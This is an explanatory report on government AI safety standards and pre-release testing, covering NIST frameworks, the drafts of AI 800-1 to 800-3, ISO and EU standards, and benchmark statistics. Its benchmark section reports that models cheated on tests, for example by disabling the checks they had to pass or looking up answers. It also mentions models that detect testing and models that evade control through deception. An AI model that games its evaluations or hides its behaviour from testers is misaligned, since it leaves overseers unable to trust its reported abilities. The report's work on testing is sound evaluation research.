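# Government standards and red-team testing for AI safety before public release

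## What AI standards and pre-release tests are, and who makes them

An AI safety standard is a published document that sets out how developers should build, measure or manage AI systems to reduce harm. A pre-release test examines an AI model before the public can use it. Governments have worked on both since about 2023, mainly for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. Standards and tests depend on each other, because a rule that developers must keep the risk of misuse low means little unless someone can measure that risk, and test scores are of little use until someone decides which ones are cause for concern.

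Governments handle AI safety more loosely than car safety. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration crash-tests cars, publishes the data and prescribes national standards. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026) contrasts this with AI, where American developers share their models with the government voluntarily and most standards are also voluntary.

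### Four kinds of document

The word "standard" covers at least four kinds of document, which differ mainly in what happens to a company that ignores them.

Government agencies write guidance on their own authority, and a company that ignores it usually faces no consequences. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has published the most guidance on AI. Its AI Risk Management Framework, from January 2023, groups the handling of AI risk under four headings: govern, map, measure and manage. In December 2026, NIST released a draft successor, the SI Risk Management Framework 2.0, for public comment (NIST, 2026). "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the US administration's term for AI since autumn 2026. NIST is also taking comments until 22 February 2027 on a much narrower draft about how to measure the help that AI gives people with a task.

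Committees write consensus standards, and the best-known source is ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, whose members are national standards bodies. Experts from those bodies debate a draft until enough of them accept it, and then the members vote. In December 2023, ISO and its electrical counterpart, the IEC, published ISO/IEC 42001. It sets requirements for an "AI management system", which covers who in a company is responsible for AI risk, how the company assesses that risk, and what records it keeps. An outside auditor can certify that a company meets the standard. The certificate covers procedures, so a company can hold one even if no outsider has tested its models.

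A standard can carry more legal weight in the European Union. The European Commission asks the European standards bodies to write a standard in support of a particular law. If it accepts the result, it publishes a reference in the EU's Official Journal, and the document becomes a harmonised standard. A company that follows it gets a presumption of conformity, which means the authorities assume the company meets the parts of the law that the standard covers until someone shows otherwise. A company may choose not to follow the standard, but it then has to prove by other means that it complies. For the EU's AI Act, the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC wrote EN 18286, on quality management, to serve as a harmonised standard, and released a draft for public comment in October 2025. Its subject overlaps a good deal with that of ISO/IEC 42001, which does not give companies a presumption of conformity.

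China has both mandatory national standards, marked with the prefix GB, and recommended ones, marked GB/T. GB 45438-2025, a mandatory standard in force since 1 September 2025, sets out how online services must label AI-generated text, images, audio and video, both visibly and in the file's metadata.

### What the tests measure

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, run on a model by software. On a benchmark of 200 virology questions, a model that answers 150 correctly scores 75%. Benchmarks are easy to repeat, and anyone can compare two models' scores on the same benchmark.

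In a red-team test, people or software act as opponents, trying in a structured way to make a system fail or do harm and changing their approach when an attempt doesn't work. The name comes from war games, in which a red team plays the enemy. President Joe Biden's Executive Order 14110, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), defined AI red-teaming as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system". These flaws included discriminatory outputs, unforeseen behaviour and the risk of deliberate misuse.

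Uplift is how much better people do a task with a model than without it. Suppose 20 out of 100 novices can complete a laboratory procedure with only the internet, and 35 out of another 100 can do it when they also have the model. The uplift is 15 percentage points. A model might answer virology exam questions very well and still be of little use to someone doing laboratory work, so some testers go to the expense of recruiting people for these trials.

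Safeguards are measures that stop a model from giving harmful help. Developers build some into the model by training it to refuse certain requests. Others are separate from the model, such as filters that scan users' questions and the model's answers.

Many misreadings of test results come from confusing a model's ability to do harm with the strength of its safeguards. If a model refuses to tell a tester how to grow a dangerous pathogen, it may lack the information, or it may contain the information but have been trained to refuse. The tester sees the same refusal either way, but the danger is quite different because refusals can be bypassed or removed. Users keep finding phrasings that get past them. Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and thieves could steal others. People with fairly modest skills can then train the refusals away. None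 of these methods helps an attacker if the model never had the information.

Testers who want to measure a model's ability try to test it without its safeguards. Developers frequently give the US government's testers models with reduced or removed safeguards, according to NIST's May 2026 announcement, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Testers also have to work on elicitation, which means drawing out the most a model can do by giving it tools, better prompts and extra computing. Otherwise, a low score may only mean that nobody tried very hard. Biden's order likewise classed a model as a "dual-use foundation model" by what it could do, or could do after easy modification, regardless of the developer's safeguards.

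An alarming result from a model tested without its safeguards does not show what an ordinary customer could get out of the version on sale. Testers have to attack the safeguards to find that out.

### Who writes and who tests

NIST is part of the US Commerce Department and is not a regulator. It works with outside parties to develop voluntary standards, guidelines and risk-management frameworks for AI, according to the law firm Wiley in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as "Super Intelligence"* (2026). It also tries to influence the standards that other bodies write. In its programme on AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on their own, NIST aims for industry-led standards and American leadership in the international standards committees.

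NIST's testing centre has had three names and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Its staff help write guidelines and, under voluntary agreements with developers, test models for abilities that might threaten national security. NIST wants them to concentrate on "demonstrable risks" and gives cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as examples. They also examine foreign models for back doors and hostile influence, and represent the United States abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology.

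Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is the American centre's closest counterpart. The British government founded it as the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and renamed it in February 2025. It too tests frontier models by agreement with developers and has no power to regulate them. Its budget is roughly eight times the American centre's, based on ABC News' figures.

The EU AI Office, a department of the European Commission, supervises the developers of general-purpose models under the AI Act. It can demand documents from them and evaluate their models without their consent.

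Singapore's AI Safety Institute grew out of a research centre at Nanyang Technological University in 2024 and has worked on how models behave in languages other than English. Japan's AI Safety Institute opened in February 2024 inside a government agency for information technology and published a guide to red-teaming that September. China's AI safety standards come mainly from TC260, the national technical committee for cybersecurity standards. It drafts both recommended and mandatory documents, and regulators can draw on them when deciding what a company must do.

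### The American centre and its three names

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023, gave NIST 270 days, until late July 2024, to produce guidelines that would let developers red-team their own models, especially dual-use foundation models. The order described these as large, broadly trained models that could pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Its examples were models that could make it much easier for non-experts to build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, automate powerful cyberattacks, or evade human control through deception. The order also required NIST to start work on benchmarks for harmful abilities, and the Energy Department to build tools for testing whether models could produce nuclear, biological and chemical threats.

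The order's other main requirement applied to companies. Biden used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets presidents direct industry for national defence, to have the Commerce Department require developers of such models to report their training plans, how they protected the weights from theft, and the results of red-team tests. Until the department set a more precise rule, this applied to any model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations, or 10<sup>23</sup> if the training data were mainly biological sequences. Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report them. The order set the threshold for clusters at a theoretical 10<sup>20</sup> operations a second. At full capacity, a cluster of exactly that size would take a million seconds, or about eleven and a half days, to perform 10<sup>26</sup> operations.

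Under the order, developers would report results from red-team tests based on NIST's guidelines once those guidelines existed. Until then, they had to report any red-team results they had on biological weapons, on finding and exploiting software flaws, on using software to influence real or virtual events, and on a model's capacity to copy itself. NIST's guidelines were voluntary, but they were going to determine which test results the government could require developers to report. Developers only had to report their results, and the order set no score that a model had to reach before release.

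Donald Trump rescinded the order with Executive Order 14148 on 20 January 2025, the first day of his second term. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) recounts this and finds that some of the same tasks appear in Trump's Executive Order 14409 of June 2026, which set up a voluntary review of new models before release.

The testing centre, which the Biden administration had announced as the US AI Safety Institute two days after the 2023 order, survived under a new name. On 29 May 2025, Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025) reported a plan to rename it while leaving its responsibilities largely unchanged. Five days later, the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) announced a different name without the word "safety", the Center for AI Standards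 and Innovation (CAISI). NIST (2025) said the centre would stay within NIST. CAISI became CAISSI in autumn 2026.

In 2025 NIST described the centre's purpose as testing and research on "harnessing and securing the potential of commercial AI systems". The description under the centre's latest name uses the same phrase, with "SI" in place of "AI". Over the longer run, however, the emphasis has shifted. The Congressional Research Service sees federal policy moving from AI safety, such as getting systems to act on human values, towards AI security, such as protecting them from cyberattack. The lists of risks partly support this. Biden's order listed evasion of human control alongside weapons and hacking, while NIST's current list omits it, although that list gives only examples.

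### "Super intelligence"

On 29 September 2026, Trump signed Executive Order 14434, which directs federal agencies to write "super intelligence" and "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" and "AI". Trump had told the UN General Assembly that "artificial" made the technology sound fake, and then held a social media vote between "super" and "superior", according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*. The official American term, usually two words, is therefore a new name for AI, whereas AI developers typically use "superintelligence" to mean a hypothetical intellect that goes beyond human abilities, as Giella (2026) explains in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*.

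The order takes its definition of AI from the existing federal statute on AI. The definition covers any machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions affecting real or virtual environments, for objectives set by people. A program that recommends films would qualify, so readers cannot tell from the term "AI" in a document's title how capable the systems it covers are.

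Dickey, in *AI by any other name?* (2026), expects companies to have to manage two vocabularies for the same systems, because statutes still use "AI" and agencies need not rewrite old regulations and contracts. The order gave Trump's science adviser 60 days to propose a legal definition of SI to Congress. By the day after the signing, NIST had retitled its long-standing topic page on AI *Super intelligence* (2017). Other agencies were slower, and in December Giella found some still writing "AI".

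### From a document to a courtroom

A standard, whatever it is called, affects what developers do through a series of steps. People at an agency or on a committee write a document. Someone turns its general demands into a test that yields a number or a finding. Testers run the test on a model, ideally before release. They may report the result only to the developer, to a government office, or to the public, and it matters a great deal which. Perhaps years later, after someone has been harmed, a court or regulator may use the document to judge whether the developer was careful enough. Different people control each step, and in the United States very little requires them to take the next one. President Biden tried to link the writing, testing and reporting through an executive order that lasted less than fifteen months.

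## How a standards body writes an AI safety standard

NIST took eighteen months to write its AI Risk Management Framework. Congress had asked for it in the National AI Initiative Act, which became law in January 2021. That July, NIST published a request for information, a notice inviting anyone to answer a set of questions. It held workshops, took comments, and published a concept paper in December 2021 and full drafts in March and August 2022. It published the final text on 26 January 2023.

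Most NIST guidance takes roughly this route. NIST's staff write the drafts, read the comments and decide which to accept, without a vote. A regulator writing a binding rule would have to answer every significant objection in public, but NIST doesn't have to because its guidance isn't binding.

A deadline can make the process much shorter. President Biden's 2023 order gave NIST 270 days to produce several AI documents, and that December NIST issued a single request for information about its tasks under the order. It released a draft of one document, the Generative AI Profile, on 29 April 2024. It published the final version on 26 July, the 270th day, along with several other products that Tech Policy Press' *Unpacking New NIST Guidance on Artificial Intelligence* (2024) summarises.

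The Trump administration wants speed too. "Everything does have to move faster," NIST official Pillitteri said in Washington Technology's *NIST aims for summer release of AI cyber guidelines* (2026). Pillitteri's team was working with CAISI on "overlays", sets of security measures tailored to different kinds of AI system. In November 2026, NIST (2026) gave the public 39 days to comment on a draft catalogue of attacks on AI systems. NIST also still gathers views in person, and more than 400 people took part in a May 2026 workshop on handling AI incidents, according to its *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026). NIST published a report on the workshop in November and listed an update of its cybersecurity incident guidelines as future work.

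### Two drafts on misuse

NIST published two full drafts of NIST AI 800-1, so readers can compare them to see how comments changed the text. The document covers deliberate misuse of powerful general-purpose models, but not accidents. For instance, a terrorist might want help with a pathogen, or a criminal might want to automate cyberattacks.

The US AI Safety Institute, as the testing centre was then called, released the first draft, NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024), on 26 July 2024 and took comments until 9 September. More than 70 experts from industry, universities and civil society sent feedback, according to NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*. The institute released the second draft, NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), on 15 January 2025 and took comments until 15 March.

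Both drafts have seven objectives, each with suggested practices for reaching it. Most of the changes NIST lists are additions, including new appendices on measuring misuse risk, on chemical and biological weapons, and on cyberattacks, and a longer section on what cloud providers, app stores and others can do. NIST also put more weight on marginal risk, which is the danger a model adds to what people could already do with existing tools. This idea particularly matters to developers who publish their models' weights, because if an equally capable model is already free to download, releasing another adds less risk than its abilities alone would suggest.

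Many of the other changes between the two texts give developers more discretion. In 2024, NIST advised developers to set a risk threshold for each "threat profile", a description of who might misuse the model, how, and with what harm. A developer would decide in advance, and record, how much risk from, say, a lone biology student was too much. The 2025 draft has no such thresholds. Developers instead match each dangerous ability to suitable safeguards and explain why those safeguards are adequate, given their own tolerance for risk.

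The advice on release is also softer. In the first draft, under the heading "Only pursue deployments where misuse risk is adequately managed", NIST advised developers that fell short to consider modifying, delaying or cancelling the release. In the second draft, it suggests modifying or delaying the release but no longer mentions cancelling it. NIST had also told developers to rely on outside red-teaming experts who were meaningfully independent of the company, but now lists independence as one of several factors to consider when choosing a team. It added the word "voluntary" to the opening sentence.

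Parts of the second draft are still demanding. Some models are safe only while outsiders can't obtain them. If a developer learns that the risk of theft has increased for such a model, NIST advises it to adjust or halt work on the model until the risk is under control. NIST also suggests that developers record the basis for each release decision in writing.

President Trump rescinded the order behind the second draft five days after it appeared. Digital Policy Alert's tracker entry, *National Institute of Standards and Technology updated guidelines on managing misuse risk*, gives the status as "processing consultation" from 15 March 2025. NIST's list of current drafts, updated in March 2026, includes both versions, but this is weak evidence that anyone was still working on AI 800-1, since the list also has drafts from 2019. NIST has meanwhile turned to narrower subjects in AI 800-2 and AI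 800-3, which cover automated tests and their statistics, and in *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). AI 800-1 seems stuck as a draft that is nearly two years old.

### Committees and zero drafts

Writing an international standard is slower, because countries have to agree. ISO and the IEC do most of their AI work in a joint committee called SC 42, set up in 2017. The American member is the American National Standards Institute, a private non-profit, so NIST has no vote of its own. NIST staff can still take part as experts.

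The process usually starts when a national body proposes a new standard. If the members agree to take it on, a working group of experts writes a draft and revises it as the national bodies comment. The text then goes to a formal ballot, in which each country has one vote. At least two-thirds of the committee's participating members who vote must approve it, and no more than a quarter of all votes may be against. If 30 participating members vote and nobody else does, a result of 21 to 9 meets the two-thirds requirement but still fails, because 9 is more than a quarter of 30. An ISO standard usually takes about three years from proposal to publication, which is a long time given how quickly AI changes.

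In a 2024 plan, NIST reported that SC 42 had relatively few projects on measurement and none on monitoring how AI systems affect society once they are in use. Lane (2026) quotes both findings in *A Possible Approach for Evaluating AI Standards Development*. A committee of this sort can agree on definitions and management procedures before anyone has worked out how to test a model for a dangerous ability.

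In March 2025, NIST began a pilot project to speed up the committees' work with what it calls zero drafts. NIST collects ideas from the public, writes as complete a text as it can, and gives it to a standards organisation as a starting point. The first topics included documenting models and datasets, and testing AI systems. The project may also broaden participation, because people who can't spend years in committee meetings can send NIST a comment.

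A zero draft saves time at the beginning by giving the working group a text to start from. The committee still has to hold its ballots, and can rewrite or reject the text. The project also lets the United States propose the wording that others then have to amend, which fits the government's stated aim of leading in these committees.

### What the documents ask of a developer

An imaginary company called Larkspur plans to release a general-purpose chatbot that can write and run code. It decides to follow the AI Risk Management Framework, the Generative AI Profile and AI 800-1.

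The framework divides its four functions into 19 categories and 72 subcategories, each describing a result the company should achieve. The Govern function is mostly about responsibility, so Larkspur adopts a risk policy, names an executive who can block a release, adds the chatbot to its inventory of AI systems and trains the staff involved. An auditor could later ask to see the policy, the inventory and the training records.

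Under Map, Larkspur writes down what the chatbot is for, who will use it and what could go wrong. Its staff note that teenagers will probably use the chatbot even if the terms of service forbid it, and that the chatbot might write malicious software. They estimate how likely and how serious each harm is, and record how much risk the company will accept. They should then know enough to decide whether to go ahead. Larkspur also now has a dated record of what it foresaw, which could embarrass the company if it foresaw a harm and did nothing.

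For Measure, Larkspur chooses tests for the harms on its list and brings in people who did not build the chatbot to help assess the results. It also records the risks it can't or won't measure. If Larkspur has no method for telling whether users become emotionally dependent on the chatbot, it should note that in the file. Otherwise, someone reading a long list of good test results could assume the company had measured every risk.

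Under Manage, Larkspur then acts on what it has learned. It can reduce a risk, avoid it by removing a feature, transfer it (for example, through insurance), or accept it. It tells customers about the risks that remain and makes sure it can switch the chatbot off. The main evidence is a reasoned decision to release the chatbot and a plan for handling incidents.

NIST wrote the framework for every kind of AI, including spam filters and medical scanners. The Generative AI Profile adapts it to systems that produce text, images and other content. NIST names 12 risks that these systems create or make worse, and suggests more than 200 actions, each tied to a subcategory of the framework. Of these risks, Larkspur would have to think about confabulation (stating falsehoods with confidence), leaks of personal data, help with chemical or biological weapons, and users who trust the chatbot too much.

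One suggested action is to set minimum thresholds and check that the system meets them before approving a release. Larkspur might decide not to launch if the chatbot invents a source in more than 2% of its answers to a fixed set of questions. The file would contain the threshold, the test result and the name of whoever approved the launch. But Larkspur would choose the 2% limit itself, and a competitor could choose 10%.

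AI 800-1 covers fewer risks in much more depth. The second draft has 20 practices, and for each one NIST gives examples of records that could show whether a developer had followed it. For Larkspur, the seven objectives would work out roughly like this:

| Objective | What Larkspur does | What it leaves on file |
|---|---|---|
| Identify potential misuse risk | Before training, studies similar models already in use, predicts what its own will be able to do, and lists who might misuse it | Threat profiles, with a risk assessment for each |
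| Plan to manage the risk | Matches dangerous abilities to safeguards and decides what to do if they fall short | Criteria for choosing safeguards, and the fallback steps |
| Protect the model from unauthorised access, if necessary | Limits which staff can reach the weights and hires security testers to try to steal them | A summary of security measures and the results of the break-in tests |
| Measure misuse risk | Tests the model's abilities, then has a red team attack its safeguards | Test methods in enough detail to repeat, and the red team's goal, expertise, time, access and results |
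| Mitigate the risk before release | Adds safeguards, estimates the risk that remains and decides whether to launch | Evidence that the safeguards work, and the reasons for the decision |
| Monitor and respond to misuse | Watches for misuse and rewards outsiders who report flaws | An incident process, bounty terms and a promise not to sue good-faith researchers |
| Disclose its practices | Publishes a report and passes verified cases of misuse to other developers | The public report and a description of how it reports incidents |

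NIST suggests starting with cheap automated tests, which can indicate that a model lacks a dangerous ability. If Larkspur's chatbot can't answer even simple questions about growing viruses, the company may be able to stop testing there. If the chatbot does well or the result is unclear, Larkspur moves on to slower, more realistic tests. The company should also account for attackers who would try harder than its testers did.

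NIST also advises developers to consider a "margin of safety" when deciding whether to release a model, because attackers keep learning how to misuse it after release. Larkspur might therefore hold back a chatbot whose estimated risk was only just acceptable on launch day. A company can replace any of NIST's practices with an alternative if it can explain why the alternative works at least as well.

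### Version 2.0 and AI agents

NIST published its *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023) about eight weeks after ChatGPT's public release. The framework now carries an online notice about its revision. The White House's AI Action Plan, issued in July 2025, required NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity, equity and inclusion, and climate change. One of the six categories under the Govern function in version 1.0 is largely about workforce diversity and inclusion, so the revision affects more than a few stray phrases.

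The draft SI Risk Management Framework 2.0, which NIST announced on 9 December 2026, keeps the functions Govern, Map, Measure and Manage, so a company that has arranged its records under those headings should not have to start again. The Action Plan's instruction applied only to the framework, but it could also affect the Generative AI Profile, whose 12 risks include "information integrity", meaning the spread of false or misleading content.

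Larkspur's chatbot can run code, and the company will probably soon want it to book travel or manage files without supervision. NIST's work on such agents comes under the AI Agent Standards Initiative, which aims for industry-led standards and American leadership abroad. CAISI launched the initiative in February 2026, according to an unsigned online guide, *NIST AI Risk Management Framework 1.0 + Generative AI Profile*. Like the 2023 framework, this work began with a request for information, which CAISI issued on agent security a month before the launch.

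### Process without a pass mark

Larkspur could complete all these records honestly and still release a dangerous chatbot, because none of the three documents sets a minimum score or a maximum level of risk. Two companies could follow AI 800-1 fully, get the same test results, and make opposite decisions about release.

NIST has good reason to leave out a pass mark, because nobody yet knows where to set one. NIST warns that a model may look dangerous on a simple benchmark but prove much less dangerous under realistic conditions. Few techniques exist for judging whether safeguards will hold up in practice. The model is also only part of the danger, since an attacker may need laboratory equipment or materials that are hard to get. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found a similar problem in a blueprint for federal AI rules, whose severe-risk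 tests and outside audits relied on methods that "do not yet exist". If the government set a pass mark anyway, developers would aim for it, and people might assume that any model that met it was safe.

This is a strong argument against an official pass mark today, but a weaker defence of NIST's decision to drop the thresholds from AI 800-1. Even if its measurements are rough, a company can say in advance what would make it stop, and outsiders could then compare its decision with what it said. Without a threshold, a company can look at the results first and then decide that they are acceptable.

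Some commenters had asked NIST to be more modest about what developers could do. SIIA, a trade association for the software and information industry, wanted NIST to label practices "aspirational" where it had no technical guidance for them. NIST did not adopt the label in the main text of the second draft, but it acknowledged in a new footnote that some objectives may not be fully achievable given the state of the science.

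The 2023 framework contains something close to a stopping rule. If an AI system poses unacceptable risks, for instance because severe harm is already happening or catastrophic risks are present, NIST says the company should stop developing and deploying it until the risks can be managed. The company itself judges when that point has come.

### Who influences the text

Another common complaint is that AI companies dominate the drafting, and there is some evidence for it. The AI Alliance, a group that IBM and Meta launched in 2023 to promote open AI development, sent NIST a detailed response to the first draft of AI 800-1 and says that NIST adopted many of its recommendations. The second draft's greater attention to open models and marginal risk is consistent with that claim, and developers in general had reason to welcome the removal of the thresholds. But lobby groups like to advertise their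 successes, and NIST may have had other reasons for these changes.

Many other organizations also commented. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, submitted *CAIP Comment on Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024), and the non-profit Institute for Security and Technology commented on the second draft. IAPS, a research institute, responded to the first draft by asking NIST to rearrange the objectives to follow a model's life cycle, from before training until after an incident. NIST kept its seven objectives but added a diagram showing where each belongs in that cycle.

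AI companies do not necessarily write the drafts either. *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025), another NIST draft, has nine authors. Two work for NIST and seven for MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government.

"Dominate" therefore seems too strong a word for companies' role in NIST's own guidance, although they clearly have influence and know more than anyone else about how their models work. The complaint is stronger for the international committees, where experts generally need an employer who will pay for years of meetings. American policy also gives some grounds for it, since Lane describes the country's approach to standards as "private sector-led".

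The number of commenters doesn't show who influenced AI 800-1, because one detailed letter may lead to more changes than fifty short ones. Tracing each change back to the people who asked for it would help. Someone could try this, since NIST opened a docket for public comments on the government's website, listed in NIST's *Guidelines* (2024), and warned commenters that their submissions were subject to release under the Freedom of Information Act.

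### Whether following a framework reduces harm

All this work assumes that companies do less harm when they follow a good standard, but good evidence for that is missing. NIST commissioned Julia Lane, a professor emerita at New York University, to report on how one might get such evidence. In her report, published in January 2026, Lane finds that there is no "formal or shared method" for measuring how the development of standards affects innovation and trust. Her report covers consensus standards like ISO's, not NIST's own guidance, but there is little reason to think the evidence for that guidance is any better.

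Lane proposes starting with a theory of change, an account of how the work is supposed to lead to the result. For a standard, experts spend time in meetings and produce a document, developers change their practices because of it, and fewer people are harmed. An evaluator can look for evidence at each step. If developers ignore a standard, for example, they may never have heard of it, in which case better publicity might help. They may also have read it and found it useless, in which case the committee has to revise it.

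Showing that a standard caused an improvement is much harder. Imagine that 50 companies follow the AI Risk Management Framework and 50 don't, and that the followers have half as many serious incidents. The framework may have helped, but careful companies are probably more likely to adopt a framework, and they might have had fewer incidents without it. Models and their uses would also have changed during the study. Lane therefore wants evaluators to find a suitable comparison group and to take measurements before and after the standard takes effect. For standards already in use, it may be too late to collect a proper baseline.

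Evaluation can also be expensive, particularly if it involves randomised trials, and Lane recommends a feasibility study first. Studies that use existing data cost much less. From another field, she cites a proposal to spend $5 million a year evaluating the body that would run a national AI research resource. The resource had a proposed budget of $2.6 billion over six years, so evaluation would take a little over 1% of it. She would also have evaluators check whether the standards themselves do harm, since governments can use technical standards to keep foreign products out of their markets.

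Evaluators would learn very little about whether the guidance in AI 800-1 works by counting incidents of the worst harms it covers. Biological attacks are rare, so a year without one is likely whether or not developers follow NIST's advice. Evaluators would need something they can observe more often, such as how long a red team takes to get past safeguards at companies that follow the guidance and at companies that don't.

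## Automated tests and the statistics behind a score

NIST suggests that developers start with cheap automated tests, usually benchmarks. In January 2026 it published draft guidance on running them, NIST AI 800-2. CAISI took comments on the draft until 31 March, and no final version seems to have followed. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, CAISI wrote the draft mainly for technical staff who test models, but also for people who read the results, such as government buyers.

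The draft has nine practices in three parts. Testers decide what to measure and choose benchmarks, then run them, then analyse and report the results. The American and British government institutes belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of such institutes from nine countries and the EU. The network published its own guide, *Best Practice*, in July 2026. *Best Practice* mostly follows the same order as the draft and is sometimes more specific.

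### Deciding what to measure

Larkspur, the imaginary chatbot company, might worry that criminals will use its product to break into computers. Under NIST's first practice, Larkspur has to state what it will use the test result for and exactly which ability it wants to measure, because "Can it hack?" is too vague to test. It could say that it is deciding whether to add safeguards before launch and wants to know whether the chatbot can exploit a known flaw in a web server without human help.

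Larkspur also has to choose whether to measure the chatbot's typical or extreme behaviour. An average score is enough to show how useful the chatbot is to programmers. But if the chatbot helps with burglary even once in fifty attempts, that may be too often, because a burglar can try fifty times.

Testers often make the mistake of measuring whatever software can easily mark. Multiple-choice questions about hacking take almost no effort to score, but a model can pick the right answers and still be unable to break into anything. The network therefore wants testers to justify using automatic marking. *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* (Smith, 2026) reports that benchmarks work best for tasks that are structured, checkable and stable over time, and less well for subjective tasks or ones that involve a human partner.

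An organisation may find that no existing benchmark fits its purpose. In August 2026, NIST published another draft, which describes how to build a custom assessment in four stages from the organisation's own objectives. NIST calls the result a "TEVV-Athlon", after testing, evaluation, verification and validation.

### Choosing the questions

Once Larkspur has decided what to measure, it looks for a benchmark that measures it. Its staff should read some of the questions, check how the software marks the answers, and consider how hard the test is. If all the leading models score 97%, the benchmark can no longer distinguish between them, and testers call it saturated.

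Leaked questions are a common problem because developers train models on huge amounts of internet text, which may include a benchmark's questions and answers. Suppose a model has memorised the answers to 30 leaked questions out of 100 and can solve 60% of the rest. It will score 72%, although its success rate on new questions is 60%. Keeping questions or answers private reduces the risk. NIST suggests that benchmark developers consider sharing written solutions only on request, to keep the solutions out of training data.

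The answer key can also be wrong. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) describes marking errors in τ-bench, which tests AI agents on customer service. An agent might solve a task, express confidence that it had succeeded, and still be marked wrong, which made it look overconfident. When the Princeton researchers used only tasks with verified answers, almost all the agents scored better at predicting their own success.

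### Setting up and running the model

Larkspur next has to settle the protocol, meaning all the procedures of the test. These include the wording of the prompts, the tools the chatbot can use, how long it may reason, and whether its safeguards are on. NIST wants the results to be comparable between models and relevant to real use, at a reasonable cost, and it wants testers to get good performance out of the model.

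These aims can conflict. Giving every model the same prompt can be unfair, because a prompt that suits one model may confuse another. The network advises testers to mark all models the same way, and to decide how far to standardise prompts based on what they want to learn.

A weak tool setup can make a dangerous model look harmless. Suppose Larkspur lets the chatbot run commands on a test server but stops it after ten, when a competent person would need forty. The chatbot fails every task and Larkspur concludes that it can't hack, but it might succeed for a criminal who lets it run more commands.

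Testers can make the opposite mistake by trying twenty prompts and reporting only the best score, which is partly due to luck. To avoid this, the network recommends dividing the questions into three groups. Testers experiment with two to five questions, use 70–80% to improve the setup, and don't look at the remaining 20–30% until the final run.

The company that hosts a model can also affect its score, because some hosts compress the model to save money or limit how much text it can take in at once. The network suggests running a few questions first and comparing the results with published scores. Testers should also expect some variation between runs, even with the model's randomness setting at zero.

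The last practice in this part is debugging, which includes checking whether the model cheated. In 2025, NIST searched the logs of its own past tests and found several kinds of cheating. On Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles, models looked up the answers online. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether models can fix real software bugs, some models found newer versions of the code, and others disabled the checks that their repairs had to pass. Each of these produced false successes in at most 0.3% of the logs. On NIST's internal version of CVE-Bench, where models are supposed to exploit a particular flaw, the figure was 4.8%, because models instead crashed the server with a flood of traffic or a similar attack.

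These figures are all lower bounds, since the search may have missed some cases. Even cheating on 4.8% of the tasks would make almost a quarter of a model's successes false if it solved 20% of the tasks in total. Testers can prevent some cheating by cutting off the internet, but this makes the test less like real use. They also have to watch for models that detect that they are being tested and behave differently.

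### How precise a score is

Larkspur runs its benchmark and the chatbot gets 80 of 100 questions right. NIST wants testers to report the uncertainty in such a score, for example with a 95% confidence interval. The standard error of a success rate *p* on *n* independent questions is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). Here it is √(0.8 × 0.2/100) = 0.04, or 4 percentage points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a margin of about 8 points, so the interval runs from 72% to 88%. If Larkspur repeated the test many times with new sets of 100 questions of the same kind, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true success rate.

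A model may answer the same question differently each time, so testers often ask each question more than once. Suppose Larkspur asks each question ten times and gets 800 correct answers out of 1,000. With *n* = 1,000, the formula gives a margin of only about 2.5 points, which is too narrow if Larkspur wants to estimate how well the chatbot handles questions of this kind.

For example, if a chatbot never changes its answers, it gets the same 80 of 100 questions right all ten times. Larkspur has paid for 1,000 answers but knows no more than it did after the first 100, and a different set of 100 questions might have been harder.

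In February 2026, NIST published *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues) as NIST AI 800-3. The paper distinguishes between two measures that testers often confuse. Benchmark accuracy is how well a model does on the questions in a benchmark, while generalised accuracy is how well it would do on all the questions the benchmark could have included.

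The difference affects the margin because there are two sources of chance. The model's success rate varies from question to question (call this variance *B*), and its answers to any one question vary from run to run (call the average of this variance *W*). With *n* questions and *m* runs of each, the standard errors are roughly:

- for benchmark accuracy, √(*W*/*nm*)
- for generalised accuracy, √(*B*/*n* + *W*/*nm*)

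More runs reduce only the part with *W* in it. Suppose Larkspur's chatbot always gets 60 of the questions right and gets the other 40 right half the time. Its average is still 80%, *B* is 0.06 and *W* is 0.10. The 95% margins, in percentage points, would then be:

| Test | Margin for these questions | Margin for all questions of the kind |
|---|---|---|
| 100 questions, once each | 6.2 | 7.8 |
| 100 questions, 10 times each | 2.0 | 5.2 |
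| 100 questions, 100 times each | 0.6 | 4.8 |
| 1,000 different questions, once each | 2.0 | 2.5 |

Larkspur's margin should have been 5.2 points for the wider claim and 2.0 for the narrower one, not 2.5 for both. Instead of running 100 questions ten times, Larkspur could have run 1,000 different questions once and estimated the chatbot's general ability much more precisely. But good questions are expensive to write, especially if an expert has to write them, while extra runs only require computing.

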